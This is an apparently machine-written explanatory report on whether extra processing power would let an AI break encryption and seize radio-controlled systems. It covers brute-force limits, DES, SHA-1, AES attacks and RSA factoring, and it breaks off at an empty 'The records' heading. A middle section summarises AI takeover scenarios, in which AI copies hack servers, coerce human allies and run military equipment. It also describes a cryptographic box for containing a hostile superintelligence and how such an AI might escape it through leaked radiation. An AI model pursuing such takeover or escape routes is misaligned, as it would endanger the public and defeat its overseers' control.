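# Whether superior processing power would let an AI break modern encryption and radio-linked systems

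## The claim, and how the strength of encryption is measured

Encryption turns a message into data that looks random to anyone who lacks a secret number, called the key. Most encryption on the internet relies on two families of methods. In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver use the same secret key. The best-known example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Public-key cryptography gives a party two keys, one secret and one that anyone may see. The calculation that links them is fast in one direction but very slow to reverse by every published method for ordinary computers. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, the first practical publicly known method of this kind, in 1977. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can work out the secret key.

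The same two families protect many radio-controlled systems, including satellites and car locks. A recurring claim in writing on AI risk is that an AI with enough processing power could defeat all these protections, read encrypted traffic and take control of anything operated by radio.

### Where the claim comes from

An early version of the claim appears in *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong by a user called Mass_Driver. ("Foom" is the forum's word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that nothing can restrain it.) The post is about an AI that stalls well short of that. Mass_Driver supposed, as an illustration, that supercomputers run at 10^20 operations a second and that the AI gets stuck at 10^25, but warned that these numbers were off by many orders of magnitude. Mass_Driver thought such a machine might still "take over every electronic device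 capable of receiving transmissions", including cars, satellites and factories, but admitted to not understanding encryption well and conceded that enough spending on security might keep people in control of their computers.

That admission drew a short argument in the comments. A user called wedrifid replied that encryption an AI couldn't break is "the easy part". The hard part, wedrifid said, is everything that is supposed to keep the secrets behind the encryption, which wedrifid compared to a blastproof shield held on with rivets and duct tape. JoshuaZ strongly disagreed, arguing that some encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and that an AI might find a fast way to factor them. JoshuaZ considered the failure of human mathematicians to find one weak evidence that none exists, and noted that in 1977 Rivest had estimated that breaking a particular 129-digit RSA number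 would take around 10^15 years, but it was broken in less than twenty.

wedrifid had already considered fast factoring. He argued that people are more likely to find a problem that even a computer the size of Jupiter couldn't solve than to build a working system around it without leaving a hole, because a real system has millions of places for errors and also has people in it. JoshuaZ thought that a solvable problem and a hole in the system were about equally likely, and the two agreed that their views differed in degree.

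Neither of them defended the claim as the post stated it, and nobody in the exchange argued that speed alone, at 10^25 operations a second, would break modern encryption.

### Three readings

"Enough processing power" can mean three different abilities. An AI might run published attacks on more or faster machines. It might find faster methods through cryptanalysis, the search for attacks that take less computation than trying every key. Or it might bypass the cipher and take the key or the message from somewhere it is unprotected. People who argue about whether AI "can break encryption" often have different abilities in mind.

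*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, an article on the consultancy site PostQuantum.com, contrasts AI with quantum computing. It describes a quantum computer as a new model of computation with a proven route to factoring large numbers, and AI as a collection of algorithms that run on ordinary silicon and excel at recognising patterns. This is a sound reply to the first reading, because calling a computer an AI doesn't make it any better at running a known attack. But it doesn't answer the second, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers lack a fast way to factor. The flat "cannot" has also become harder to defend since December 2026, when *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the companies' unreleased models had found flaws in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always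 existed'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies will withhold their methods and switch their own systems by mid-2027.

AI Frontiers' essay *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) makes the fullest case for worrying about faster methods. It warns that AI mathematicians could find efficient ways to undo the operations on which public-key encryption depends, perhaps all of them. The essay presents the risk to symmetric ciphers as much smaller, for a reason that seems right. There are a great many ways to scramble data thoroughly, and nearly all of them appear far harder to run backwards than forwards, so it would be surprising if one trick undid them all. Public-key encryption needs operations with a special structure that lets strangers agree on a secret. Mathematicians know only a few such operations, and an attack can exploit their structure. The essay cites the cryptographer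 Bruce Schneier, who describes symmetric cryptography as "so much nonlinear muddle" and public-key cryptography as all number theory.

Andersen Cheng, in *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*, raises a similar worry with a weaker argument. Cheng chairs a company called Post-Quantum, so has a commercial interest in the answer. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that some had expected to need quantum simulation. Cheng reasons that if AI on ordinary computers can do that, the threat to public-key encryption may be closer than the expected arrival of quantum computers suggests. That may be so, but success with proteins is very weak evidence about factoring, because the two problems have little in common except that both have been linked to quantum computers.

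The third reading needs no mathematics. A reader commenting under Schneier's *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) wrote that AI doesn't have to break the tokens that keep people logged in to online services, it only has to know how to steal them. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes an apocalyptic example, in which hundreds of millions of AI copies, each no smarter than a capable human, find security holes in company servers, recruit human allies by persuasion or threat, and operate robots and military equipment from a distance. This is the takeover of remote-controlled machines that Mass_Driver had in mind, and none of the steps requires breaking a cipher.

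Some people who take superintelligence seriously have even proposed relying on encryption to contain it. In 2010, Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed running a hostile superintelligence under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program in encrypted form without learning anything about it except its length. The AI could have no detectable effect on the outside world unless it broke the encryption. This depends on a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being too hard to solve, and Christiano said in the comments that the quarantine would hold "unless my computational assumptions are incorrect". For the exceptionally paranoid, Christiano added that computations involving the secret key give off radiation, and that a powerful enough AI might use that radiation to recover the key without breaking the cipher.

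### One secure connection

The relevant reading depends on which part of a system the attacker targets. A browser uses several kinds of cryptography to open a secure web page, one whose address begins with "https".

A secure connection between a browser and a server starts with key exchange, the step in which the two agree on a secret key over an open channel. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method in 1976 that works the same way with tiny numbers as with huge ones. Suppose the browser, the server and anyone listening all know the numbers 29 and 2. The browser picks a secret number, 5, raises 2 to that power, divides by 29 and sends the remainder, which is 3. The server picks 12, does the same and sends 7. The browser then raises 7 to the power 5, and the server raises 3 to the power 12. Each divides by 29 again and gets a remainder of 16, because both have in effect raised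 2 to the power 5 × 12. An eavesdropper who has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7 still needs one of the secret exponents to work out the key, and here can find one in at most 28 guesses. Real connections use numbers hundreds of digits long or, more often, points on an elliptic curve, which leave far too many possibilities to guess.

At this stage the browser shares a secret with another party but does not know who that party is. An impostor in the middle could run one exchange with the browser and another with the server, then pass the messages along while reading them. To prevent this, the server sends a digital signature, which is data that proves who issued a message and that nobody has altered it. The server computes the signature from the messages just exchanged, using a long-term secret key, and the browser checks it with the matching public key. That public key arrives in a certificate signed by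 an organisation the browser already trusts. Both sides then derive keys from the agreed secret and use them to encrypt everything else they send, including the page and the password, with a symmetric cipher, because symmetric ciphers are far faster than public-key methods.

An attacker gains the most by reversing the key exchange, because this makes it possible to decrypt recorded sessions, even those recorded years before the attack existed. AI Frontiers notes that many people believe intelligence agencies already collect encrypted traffic for this purpose. Forging signatures lets the attacker pose as a bank or software company, but only in live connections the attacker can intercept, and it doesn't decrypt old recordings. Searching for the symmetric cipher's key decrypts only one session, because the next session has a new key. An attacker who controls the laptop or the server needs none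 of these methods, because the message is in plain text at both ends.

Radio links use the same parts, though often fewer of them. A satellite's receiver picks up any strong enough transmission on its frequency, but a protected satellite acts only on messages that prove their origin with a shared key or a signature. Some devices don't check for proof, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can command them using very little computation. Mass_Driver's phrase "capable of receiving transmissions" therefore covers far more machines than extra processing power would let an AI control.

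### Security level

Cryptographers rate each of these parts by its security level, which is n bits if the best known attack takes about 2^n basic operations. No known attack on a sound symmetric cipher is much faster than brute force, or trying every possible key until one works, so the cipher's security level is roughly its key length in bits.

A three-bit key is one of eight strings, from 000 to 111. Add a fourth bit and each of the eight becomes two, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, so there are sixteen to try. The same thing happens at every length, which is why a 129-bit key takes twice the work of a 128-bit key. (On average the right key turns up halfway through the search. That takes one off the exponent, and people usually ignore it.)

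Each bit added to a key doubles the work of a brute-force search, so raw speed helps an attacker little. A computer a thousand times faster offsets only about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024, and one a million times faster offsets about twenty. The defender can add bits with little extra computation. AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key, but the longer key takes 2^128 times as much work to find by brute force.

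With public-key methods, key length overstates the security level, because attackers have faster methods than trying every key. A 2,048-bit RSA key is conventionally rated at only about 112 bits of security.

Because the definition counts only known attacks, the measured strength of a cipher can fall very far in a day if someone finds a faster method. More computation has a steadier effect, as each doubling lets an attacker break encryption that is one bit stronger. SIKE, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, had passed early rounds of vetting by the US standards agency NIST when, in 2022, researchers published an attack that took an hour on an ordinary PC. Better factoring methods and more machines both contributed to factoring the 129-digit number in JoshuaZ's example. Measured strength doesn't account for attacks that bypass the cipher, such as stealing the key, which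 is no harder with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit one.

### A budget to measure attacks against

A security level measures how much computation an attack needs. To judge whether anyone could carry out an attack, this report compares it with a reference amount of computation, 10^21 simple operations a second for one year. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^28 operations, or about 2^95.

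The network of machines that maintains the digital currency Bitcoin already runs at this rate. The machines compete by computing hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, until one has a rare pattern. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts the network at 1,038.6 exahashes (1.04 × 10^21 hashes) a second from 27 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) gives a similar 30-day average for late October. If one hash counts as one operation, the whole network would take a year to perform the operations in the reference budget.

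The world's AI chips look stronger still. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Twenty million of them would perform about 4 × 10^22 operations a second, forty times the reference rate. By Epoch AI's figures, total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

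| Computation | Operations a second | Total in a year | One "operation" is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference budget | 10^21 | 2^95 | any simple step | |
| Bitcoin network, late November 2026 | 1.04 × 10^21 | 2^95 | one Bitcoin hash | BTC Mining Markets |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 4 × 10^22 | 2^100 | one 8-bit arithmetic step | Epoch AI |
| The AI imagined in 2010 | 10^25 | 2^108 | unspecified | *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* |

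These differences are small when measured in bits. Running at forty times the reference rate adds about five bits. Growth of 3.3 times a year adds 1.7 bits annually, so AI chips would take about sixteen years to get from their 2025 level of 2^100 to 2^128. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that the spending behind this growth will continue past 2026. Mass_Driver's machine, running at full capacity for a year, would fall short of a 128-bit security level by a factor of about a million.

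All of this treats very different operations as equivalent. A Bitcoin hash is two passes through a function called SHA-256, each with 64 rounds of mixing, for a total of roughly 4,000 additions, rotations and logical steps on 32-bit numbers. Bitcoin-mining chips have this calculation wired into their circuits and can't test an AES key or factor a number. AI chips are more flexible, but their headline speed is for multiplying large matrices of low-precision numbers. Epoch AI cautions that its H100-equivalents are based on maximum 8-bit specifications and that different chips have different strengths. That caution applies to comparisons among AI chips, and comparisons with machines built for other work are less reliable still.

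Ciphers and hashes need exact manipulation of bits, and the parts of an H100 that can do this run at roughly a hundredth of the chip's advertised rate. Each Bitcoin hash takes 4,000 steps, so 20 million H100s would compute about 10^17 hashes a second. That is about a ten-thousandth of the Bitcoin network's rate, even though the chips' advertised operations per second are forty times the network's hashes per second.

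Factoring a large RSA number, by contrast, is also limited by memory and communication. It ends with solving an enormous system of linear equations, and the machines doing this need a lot of memory and fast connections to each other, so a million scattered computers would accomplish much less than their total speed suggests. For symmetric ciphers, the usual definition of the security level counts each key trial as one simple operation, which understates the attacker's work by a factor of hundreds or thousands on general-purpose hardware. A brute-force search that exceeds the reference budget by that count would exceed it by more on real machines.

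## Breaking symmetric ciphers and hash functions by trying every key

Brute force requires only a machine that can test keys and a way to recognise the right one. It doesn't depend on insight into the cipher, so it benefits more directly from a faster computer than other attacks do.

### How the search works

AES encrypts a message in blocks of 16 bytes. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed lookup table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with material from the key (Nasr and Carlini, *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*). The last round leaves out the mixing. Anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards to decrypt the message.

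Suppose an attacker has one encrypted block and knows the text it came from, perhaps because messages of that type always start the same way. The attacker encrypts the known text with the first possible key, 128 zeros, and compares the result with the real encrypted block. If they differ, the attacker adds one to the key and tries again. A matching key may still be wrong, because with 2^128 keys and 2^128 possible blocks, on average about one wrong key will also produce the right block by chance. The attacker can rule out a wrong key by testing it on a second known block.

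An attacker who knows none of the text can look for output that resembles language. Curi Martínez and Ramele (2026), in *Renting the Cracking Machine*, did this with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the older American cipher that AES replaced, using a Spanish poem as the secret message. DES works on blocks of eight bytes. Their program decrypted one block with each key and kept the key only if all eight bytes were printable characters. About one wrong key in 2,800 passes this test. The program then decrypted more blocks with the remaining keys and scored the results by how closely their letter frequencies matched Spanish. Since nearly every wrong key fails at the first block, not knowing the text adds very little computation.

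Each key can be tried independently of the others. Curi Martínez and Ramele split the DES keys into 37 equal ranges and gave one range to each of 37 rented machines, which had nothing to report until one of them found the key. Twice as many machines would have taken half the time for about the same total rent. *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* (2020) states that the search "parallelizes perfectly". Few large computations do, but a brute-force search, unlike factoring, can run on a million cheap chips that never communicate. If processing power alone were enough to break modern encryption, it should therefore be able to do so by brute-force search.

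### AES at 10^21 keys a second

Suppose a machine could test 10^21 keys a second. That is faster than the reference budget allows, because a single AES encryption takes 160 table lookups plus other operations.

On average, the search ends halfway, after 2^127 keys, or about 1.7 × 10^38. At 10^21 keys a second, that takes 1.7 × 10^17 seconds, or 5.4 billion years, somewhat longer than the Earth has existed. The chance of finding the key within a year is about one in 11 billion. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* calculates 5 × 10^21 years for a machine testing a billion keys a second, so making that machine a trillion times faster still leaves a search of billions of years. The AI that Mass_Driver imagined in 2010, running at 10^25 operations a second, would need about 540,000 years even if each operation tested a complete key.

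For AES-256, an attacker would have to try 2^255 keys on average, which would take about 1.8 × 10^48 years. That is roughly 10^38 times the age of the universe (about 1.4 × 10^10 years).

A properly chosen key is random, so no order of guessing is better than any other, and a clever AI could speed up the search only by designing better chips. An attacker may find a key much sooner if it isn't random, as when software derives it from a person's password, or if it is short, as in some radio systems.

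### The energy needed to count

Another argument comes from physics and doesn't depend on how fast the chips are. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. That lowers the cell's entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum energy is kT ln 2 for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

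A machine that runs through every key has to hold each one in turn. Assume that it erases just one bit each time it moves to the next key, and ignore the energy needed to test the keys. Counting to 2^128 then takes

2^128 × 2.9 × 10^-21 J ≈ 9.8 × 10^17 J,

or about 270 terawatt-hours. The world generates roughly a hundred times that much electricity in a year. This is a large amount of energy, but a big country could supply it.

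Counting to 2^256 takes about 3.3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so the count would use the Sun's entire output for more than 10^22 years, and the Sun has only about five billion years left. Cooling the machine to 3 degrees above absolute zero, close to the temperature of deep space, would divide the energy needed by a hundred, which makes no practical difference.

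If a machine erases a bit for every key, then, thermodynamics rules out a search of all 256-bit keys but permits a search of all 128-bit keys. People sometimes use the argument as though it protected both. AES-128 is safe from such a search because it would take too long and because real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit. A good Bitcoin-mining machine of the mid-2020s uses about 15 trillionths of a joule for each hash, roughly five billion times the minimum for erasing one bit. If testing an AES key took a tenth as much energy as that, the average search would still use more than two million years' worth of the world's electricity. *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* also concludes that the electricity bill alone makes a 128-bit search economically impossible.

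The argument against a 256-bit search has a gap, because Landauer's bound applies to erasing information and a computer doesn't have to erase any. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation reversibly. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything.

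Key search suits this method well. Adding one to a counter is already reversible, because subtracting one restores the old value. The machine would test a key, stop if it matched, and otherwise run the test backwards to clear its intermediate results before trying the next key. In principle it could go through all 2^256 keys and erase almost nothing, so the figure of 10^22 years of sunlight applies only to computers that work as today's do.

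Reversible computing removes the minimum energy requirement but none of the steps, and running each test backwards roughly doubles the time. The known designs for reversible circuits also save energy by running slowly, and any real machine must erase some information to correct its errors, which takes energy. A machine would have to test nearly 4 × 10^59 keys a second to cover half the 256-bit keys before the Sun burns out, more than 10^38 times the rate assumed above. The number of keys is therefore a better reason to trust AES-256 than the more often quoted energy argument.

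### DES, where brute force won

Brute force has broken one major cipher, DES. IBM designed it, the National Security Agency (NSA) modified it, and the US government made it a federal standard in 1977. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In the 1990s, Michael Wiener designed a $1 million machine that would take 3.5 hours on average to find a key.

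American officials kept saying that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to break a single DES message. To prove them wrong, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and in July 1998 entered it in a code-breaking contest run by RSA Laboratories. The machine was an ordinary PC attached to a large array of custom chips. According to Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms behind the design, more than 37,000 search units were running when the machine found the key. Each unit tried keys and applied a quick test to the output, and the PC rechecked the few keys that passed more strictly. The machine searched 88 billion keys a second for 56 hours and decrypted the message, which read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

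Multiplying those two figures gives 1.8 × 10^16 keys, only a quarter of the total, so EFF was lucky. At the same speed, an average search would take 4.7 days. Luck makes all such records hard to compare, as Diffie (1998) says of two earlier searches in the foreword to EFF's book about the machine. Volunteers ran both searches on computers across the internet. The first found its key after covering 25% of the possibilities, and the second, which took 39 days, after covering 85%. EFF's machine later joined nearly 100,000 PCs in another contest and helped find a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, at a combined 245 billion keys a second, according to EFF's *Cracking DES* page.

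The volunteers' searches had already shown that DES was weak. Diffie thought the machine mattered more, because a single cabinet of chips can work in private, while a vast collaboration over the internet is too visible to use against real secrets.

By 2026 an attacker could rent cloud machines to find a DES key instead of building hardware. Curi Martínez and Ramele estimated that this would cost about $1.2 million on average, or $2.3 million to try every key. An attacker who rented 140,000 machines could expect to finish in about a day. They extrapolated these figures from much smaller searches, the longest of which took 87 minutes and cost $18, but this seems safe because the search time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of keys.

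The attack would cost more in 2026 than EFF's entire machine did in 1998 because the rented machines used general-purpose processors, which are poorly suited to this work. Each machine tested only 2.9 million keys a second. Curi Martínez and Ramele cite a measurement of 3.87 billion keys a second on a single RTX 3070, a gaming graphics card. At that speed, one card would find a DES key in about three and a half months on average, and 23 cards would match the 1998 machine. A machine testing 10^21 keys a second would find the key in 36 millionths of a second on average.

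DES was broken because its keys were too short. An AES-128 key is 72 bits longer. If EFF's machine could have tested AES keys as quickly as DES keys, its average search would have taken about 6 × 10^19 years instead of 4.7 days.

### Why collisions are easier to find

A hash function turns a message of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. It has no key to guess, so a brute-force attack hashes one message after another until the right fingerprint appears. The difficulty depends on whether the attacker needs a message with a particular fingerprint or a collision, which is any two messages that share a fingerprint.

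Collisions matter because of digital signatures. To sign a long document, a computer hashes it and signs the hash. An attacker who can prepare a harmless contract and a harmful one with the same hash can get someone to sign the first, then attach that signature to the second.

Finding a collision takes far less work than matching a given fingerprint, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. There are 365 possible birthdays, but 23 people make 253 pairs, and any of those pairs might match. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of people. SHA-1, for many years the most common hash function, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Matching a given one takes about 2^160 trials. But 2^80 messages make about 2^159 pairs, each with one chance in 2^160 of matching, so a collision is fairly likely. The attacker needs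 to try only about the square root of the number of possible fingerprints, which halves the exponent from 160 to 80.

This is why designers make hashes twice as long as keys of the same strength. The times below assume 10^21 trials a second and no weakness in the cipher or hash.

| Target | Trials needed | Time at 10^21 a second |
|---|---|---|
| DES key | 2^55 | 36 microseconds |
| Collision in a 160-bit hash, such as SHA-1 | 2^80 | 20 minutes |
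| AES-128 key | 2^127 | 5.4 billion years |
| Collision in a 256-bit hash, such as SHA-256 | 2^128 | 11 billion years |
| AES-256 key | 2^255 | 1.8 × 10^48 years |

In the second row, processing power alone is enough. The Bitcoin network already computes about 10^21 hashes a second, using a different and somewhat slower hash function. A network of that size with chips made for SHA-1 could find collisions in an afternoon, even if no one had discovered a flaw in the function.

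### The SHA-1 collisions of 2017 and 2020

Nobody built that network, because cryptanalysis made it unnecessary. *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions*, a 2019 talk by Leurent and Peyrin, traces how the number of operations needed fell. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described a theoretical attack that would take 2^69 operations instead of 2^80, and by 2010 Marc Stevens had another, also theoretical, that would take 2^61.

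The first real SHA-1 collision came in 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two visibly different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. drand's *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision* (2025) puts the work at more than 9 × 10^18 SHA-1 computations, or about 2^63, equivalent to one ordinary processor running for 6,500 years and one graphics processor running for 110 years. The work was spread over many rented machines and cost about $110,000, according to ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger*.

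In the 2017 attack, both files had to start with the same data, which limits what a forger can do. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker instead picks two different beginnings and computes extra data to add to each so that the hashes match. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, carried out the first practical attack of this kind on SHA-1, after reducing the work required from 2^67.1 operations to 2^63.4. They used 900 mid-range gaming cards for two months. Renting the cards should have cost about $45,000, but they paid about $75,000, partly because prices were higher at the time and partly because they wasted some effort in preparation. They used the collision to make two encryption keys in the names of different people, so that a signature certifying one key would also be valid for the other.

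The same improvements brought an ordinary SHA-1 collision down to 2^61.2 operations, or about $11,000. At that price per operation, a brute-force search of 2^80 operations would have cost around $5 billion, so better mathematics made the attack about 450,000 times cheaper. Reaching $11,000 also required graphics cards to lower the cost of each operation. Better methods contributed at least as much as faster computers to breaking SHA-1, though it is sometimes listed with DES as an example of what faster computers can break.

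### Shortcuts against the full AES

Cryptographers have looked for a comparable shortcut against AES since it became public in the late 1990s. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first attack on the full AES-128 that recovers the key with less work than brute force. The attack groups keys that share much of the calculation, does the shared part once per group and recomputes only what differs. It still has to consider every key, but each takes slightly less work, which reduces the total from 2^128 operations to 2^126.1.

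That version required the victim to encrypt 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choosing. In *Bicliques with Minimal Data and Time Complexity for AES (Extended Version)*, Bogdanov, Chang and colleagues (2014) used a computer to search the most promising class of these attacks for the best ones. The most practical one needs only two known blocks of text and takes 2^126.67 operations. If each operation counts as one key trial in the example above, going through every possible key takes 4.3 billion years instead of 10.8 billion.

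The fastest version takes 2^125.56 operations, which is 5.4 times less work than brute force and would cut the time to about two billion years. For AES-256, the fastest takes 2^253.87, a similar saving. But these versions require the full codebook, a list of all 2^128 possible blocks and what each becomes under the victim's key. Someone who had that list could already decrypt any block by looking it up, and would hardly need the key. Bogdanov, Chang and their co-authors took their results as a sign that this line of attack had nearly reached its limit.

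*Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) describes an attack that recovers a key for the full AES-256 in 2^99.5 operations, far fewer than trying every key. This would take about 28 years at the reference rate. By that measure, AES-256 is weaker than AES-128. The attack works only if the victim encrypts data under several keys that are related in a way the attacker has chosen, and it needs about 2^99.5 blocks of that data. Software that picks each key at random doesn't create such relationships, so an eavesdropper can't use the attack to read its traffic. The result matters to designers who build other things out of AES.

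The other well-known attacks work on weakened versions with fewer rounds. An AI model found an improved attack of this kind in July 2026. It applies to seven of AES-128's ten rounds, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that it doesn't affect any system in use.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported undisclosed weaknesses. Their statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so it doesn't prove that AES is safe. However, the companies recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, which suggests that AES is safe because that move replaces public-key methods and keeps symmetric ciphers. The NSA's list of algorithms for the move, which Stern (2026) presented in March, before the joint statement, includes AES-256 and the longer hash functions SHA-384 and SHA-512, but not AES-128. The usual reason for preferring the longer key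 is Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that would take roughly the square root of the number of steps needed to try every key.

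## Factoring RSA keys

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, so the only obstacle for an attacker is the amount of computation needed to factor it. An eavesdropper on AES traffic, by contrast, sees nothing that narrows the search for a random key.

### RSA with small numbers

A small RSA key can be made from the primes 17 and 83, whose product is 1,411. The public key consists of 1,411 and an exponent, here 3. To send the number 12 in secret, anyone can cube it to get 1,728, divide by 1,411 and send the remainder, 317. The key's owner raises 317 to the power 875, divides by 1,411 and gets a remainder of 12.

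The secret exponent, 875, comes from the primes. Subtracting one from each gives 16 and 82, whose product is 1,312. Raising a number to a power that is one more than a multiple of 1,312 leaves its remainder unchanged, and 3 × 875 = 2,625 is one more than twice 1,312. Cubing a number and then raising it to the power 875 therefore gives the number back. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the secret exponent, and anyone who found the exponent could quickly work out the primes.

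Finding the prime factors in this example takes seven trial divisions, by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. A 2,048-bit key has 617 digits and its primes have about 308 each, so trial division is too slow on any computer.

RSA signatures use the same numbers in the opposite order. The owner raises a hash of the message to the secret power, and anyone can undo this with the public exponent. What an attacker gains by factoring a key depends on whether the key is used for encryption or signatures. Older versions of TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, let a browser choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's RSA key, so factoring that key would decrypt every recorded session that used it. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, dropped this option and kept RSA only for signatures, so factoring a server's key does not decrypt recorded TLS 1.3 sessions.

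### Factoring with squares

The best methods find the primes indirectly, by looking for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by 1,411. Then 1,411 divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Unless 1,411 divides one of the brackets, 17 divides one and 83 divides the other. Euclid's method for finding common divisors then extracts the primes almost instantly, even when the numbers are huge.

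Such pairs are rare, but an attacker can build one from pieces. The squares of numbers just above the square root of 1,411 (about 37.6) leave small remainders when divided by 1,411, and small numbers often factor into small primes.

| Number | Its square, minus 1,411 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 33 | 3 × 11 |
| 39 | 110 | 2 × 5 × 11 |
| 40 | 189 | 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 |
| 41 | 270 | 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 |

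None of these remainders is a square, but the product of 33, 110 and 270 is 990², because every prime appears in it an even number of times. (The row for 40 can't be used because no other row has a 7 to pair with its 7.) Dividing 38 × 39 × 41 by 1,411 leaves a remainder of 89. So 89² and 990² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,411, and the largest number that divides both 990 − 89 = 901 and 1,411 is 17.

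This is a miniature version of the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. As the number to be factored grows, so do the remainders, and fewer of them factor completely into small primes. The number field sieve, which developed from an idea John Pollard circulated in 1988, works with smaller numbers and is the fastest published classical method for large RSA keys.

### The stages of the number field sieve

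The calculation starts with the choice of a polynomial. In base 11, 1,411 has the digits 1, 0, 7 and 3, because it equals 11³ + 7 × 11 + 3. The polynomial x³ + 7x + 3 therefore equals 1,411 when x is 11. For a pair of whole numbers a and b, the sieve then checks whether a − 11b and a³ + 7ab² + 3b³ both split into small primes. With a = 2 and b = 1, the values are −9 and 25, and both do. Cryptographers call such a success a relation. For a number hundreds of digits long, both values are much shorter than the remainders in the quadratic sieve, so relations are more common. Some polynomials produce far more relations than others, and many machines can search for good ones without communicating.

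Sieving collects the relations and is most of the work. Values divisible by 5, for example, recur at regular intervals, so a program can mark them all without dividing, then do the same for the other small primes and keep the values with the most marks. Each machine gets its own range of a and b and sends back what it finds, so even slow machines on other continents can contribute. Stamm-Wilbrandt's *RSA_numbers* quotes a description of parts of the calculation, including sieving, as "massively distributed".

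Linear algebra is much harder to divide among many computers. Each relation becomes a row in a huge table that records whether each prime appears an odd or even number of times, and the software must find a set of rows in which every prime appears an even number of times in total. Inspection was enough in the small example, but for a large key the software repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by the whole table, and each multiplication needs the complete result of the one before. The machines have to exchange large amounts of data at every step, so a slow connection delays them all. Programmers can divide the work into a few separate sequences and give each to its own cluster, but they can't divide it among a million home computers.

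The final stage computes the square roots and extracts the factors. It takes little computation compared with the earlier stages. Sometimes it finds no useful factors because the entire number being factored divides one of the brackets, so the software tries another combination of rows.

### How the cost grows

The running time of the number field sieve on a number N is roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

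where exp is the exponential function and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out a factor that changes slowly with the size of N, so it can't predict the time for a particular key. It is useful for comparing keys, most reliably when their lengths are close.

| Length of key | Cost compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 0.39 |
| 896 bits | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 |
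| 2,048 bits | 35 billion |

The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same figure for 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much computation as factoring a 1,024-bit key. A symmetric cipher would need only 30 extra bits for the same increase. Going from 862 to 896 bits multiplies the work of factoring an RSA key by only 2.6, while adding 34 bits to an AES key would multiply the work of a brute-force search by 17 billion. This is why RSA keys have to be so long, and why faster computers help more against RSA than against AES.

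Small RSA keys are now trivial to factor. On an ordinary desktop processor, Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 59-digit number in one second, a 100-digit number in about an hour and a half, and a 110-digit number in just under 14 hours.

### The records

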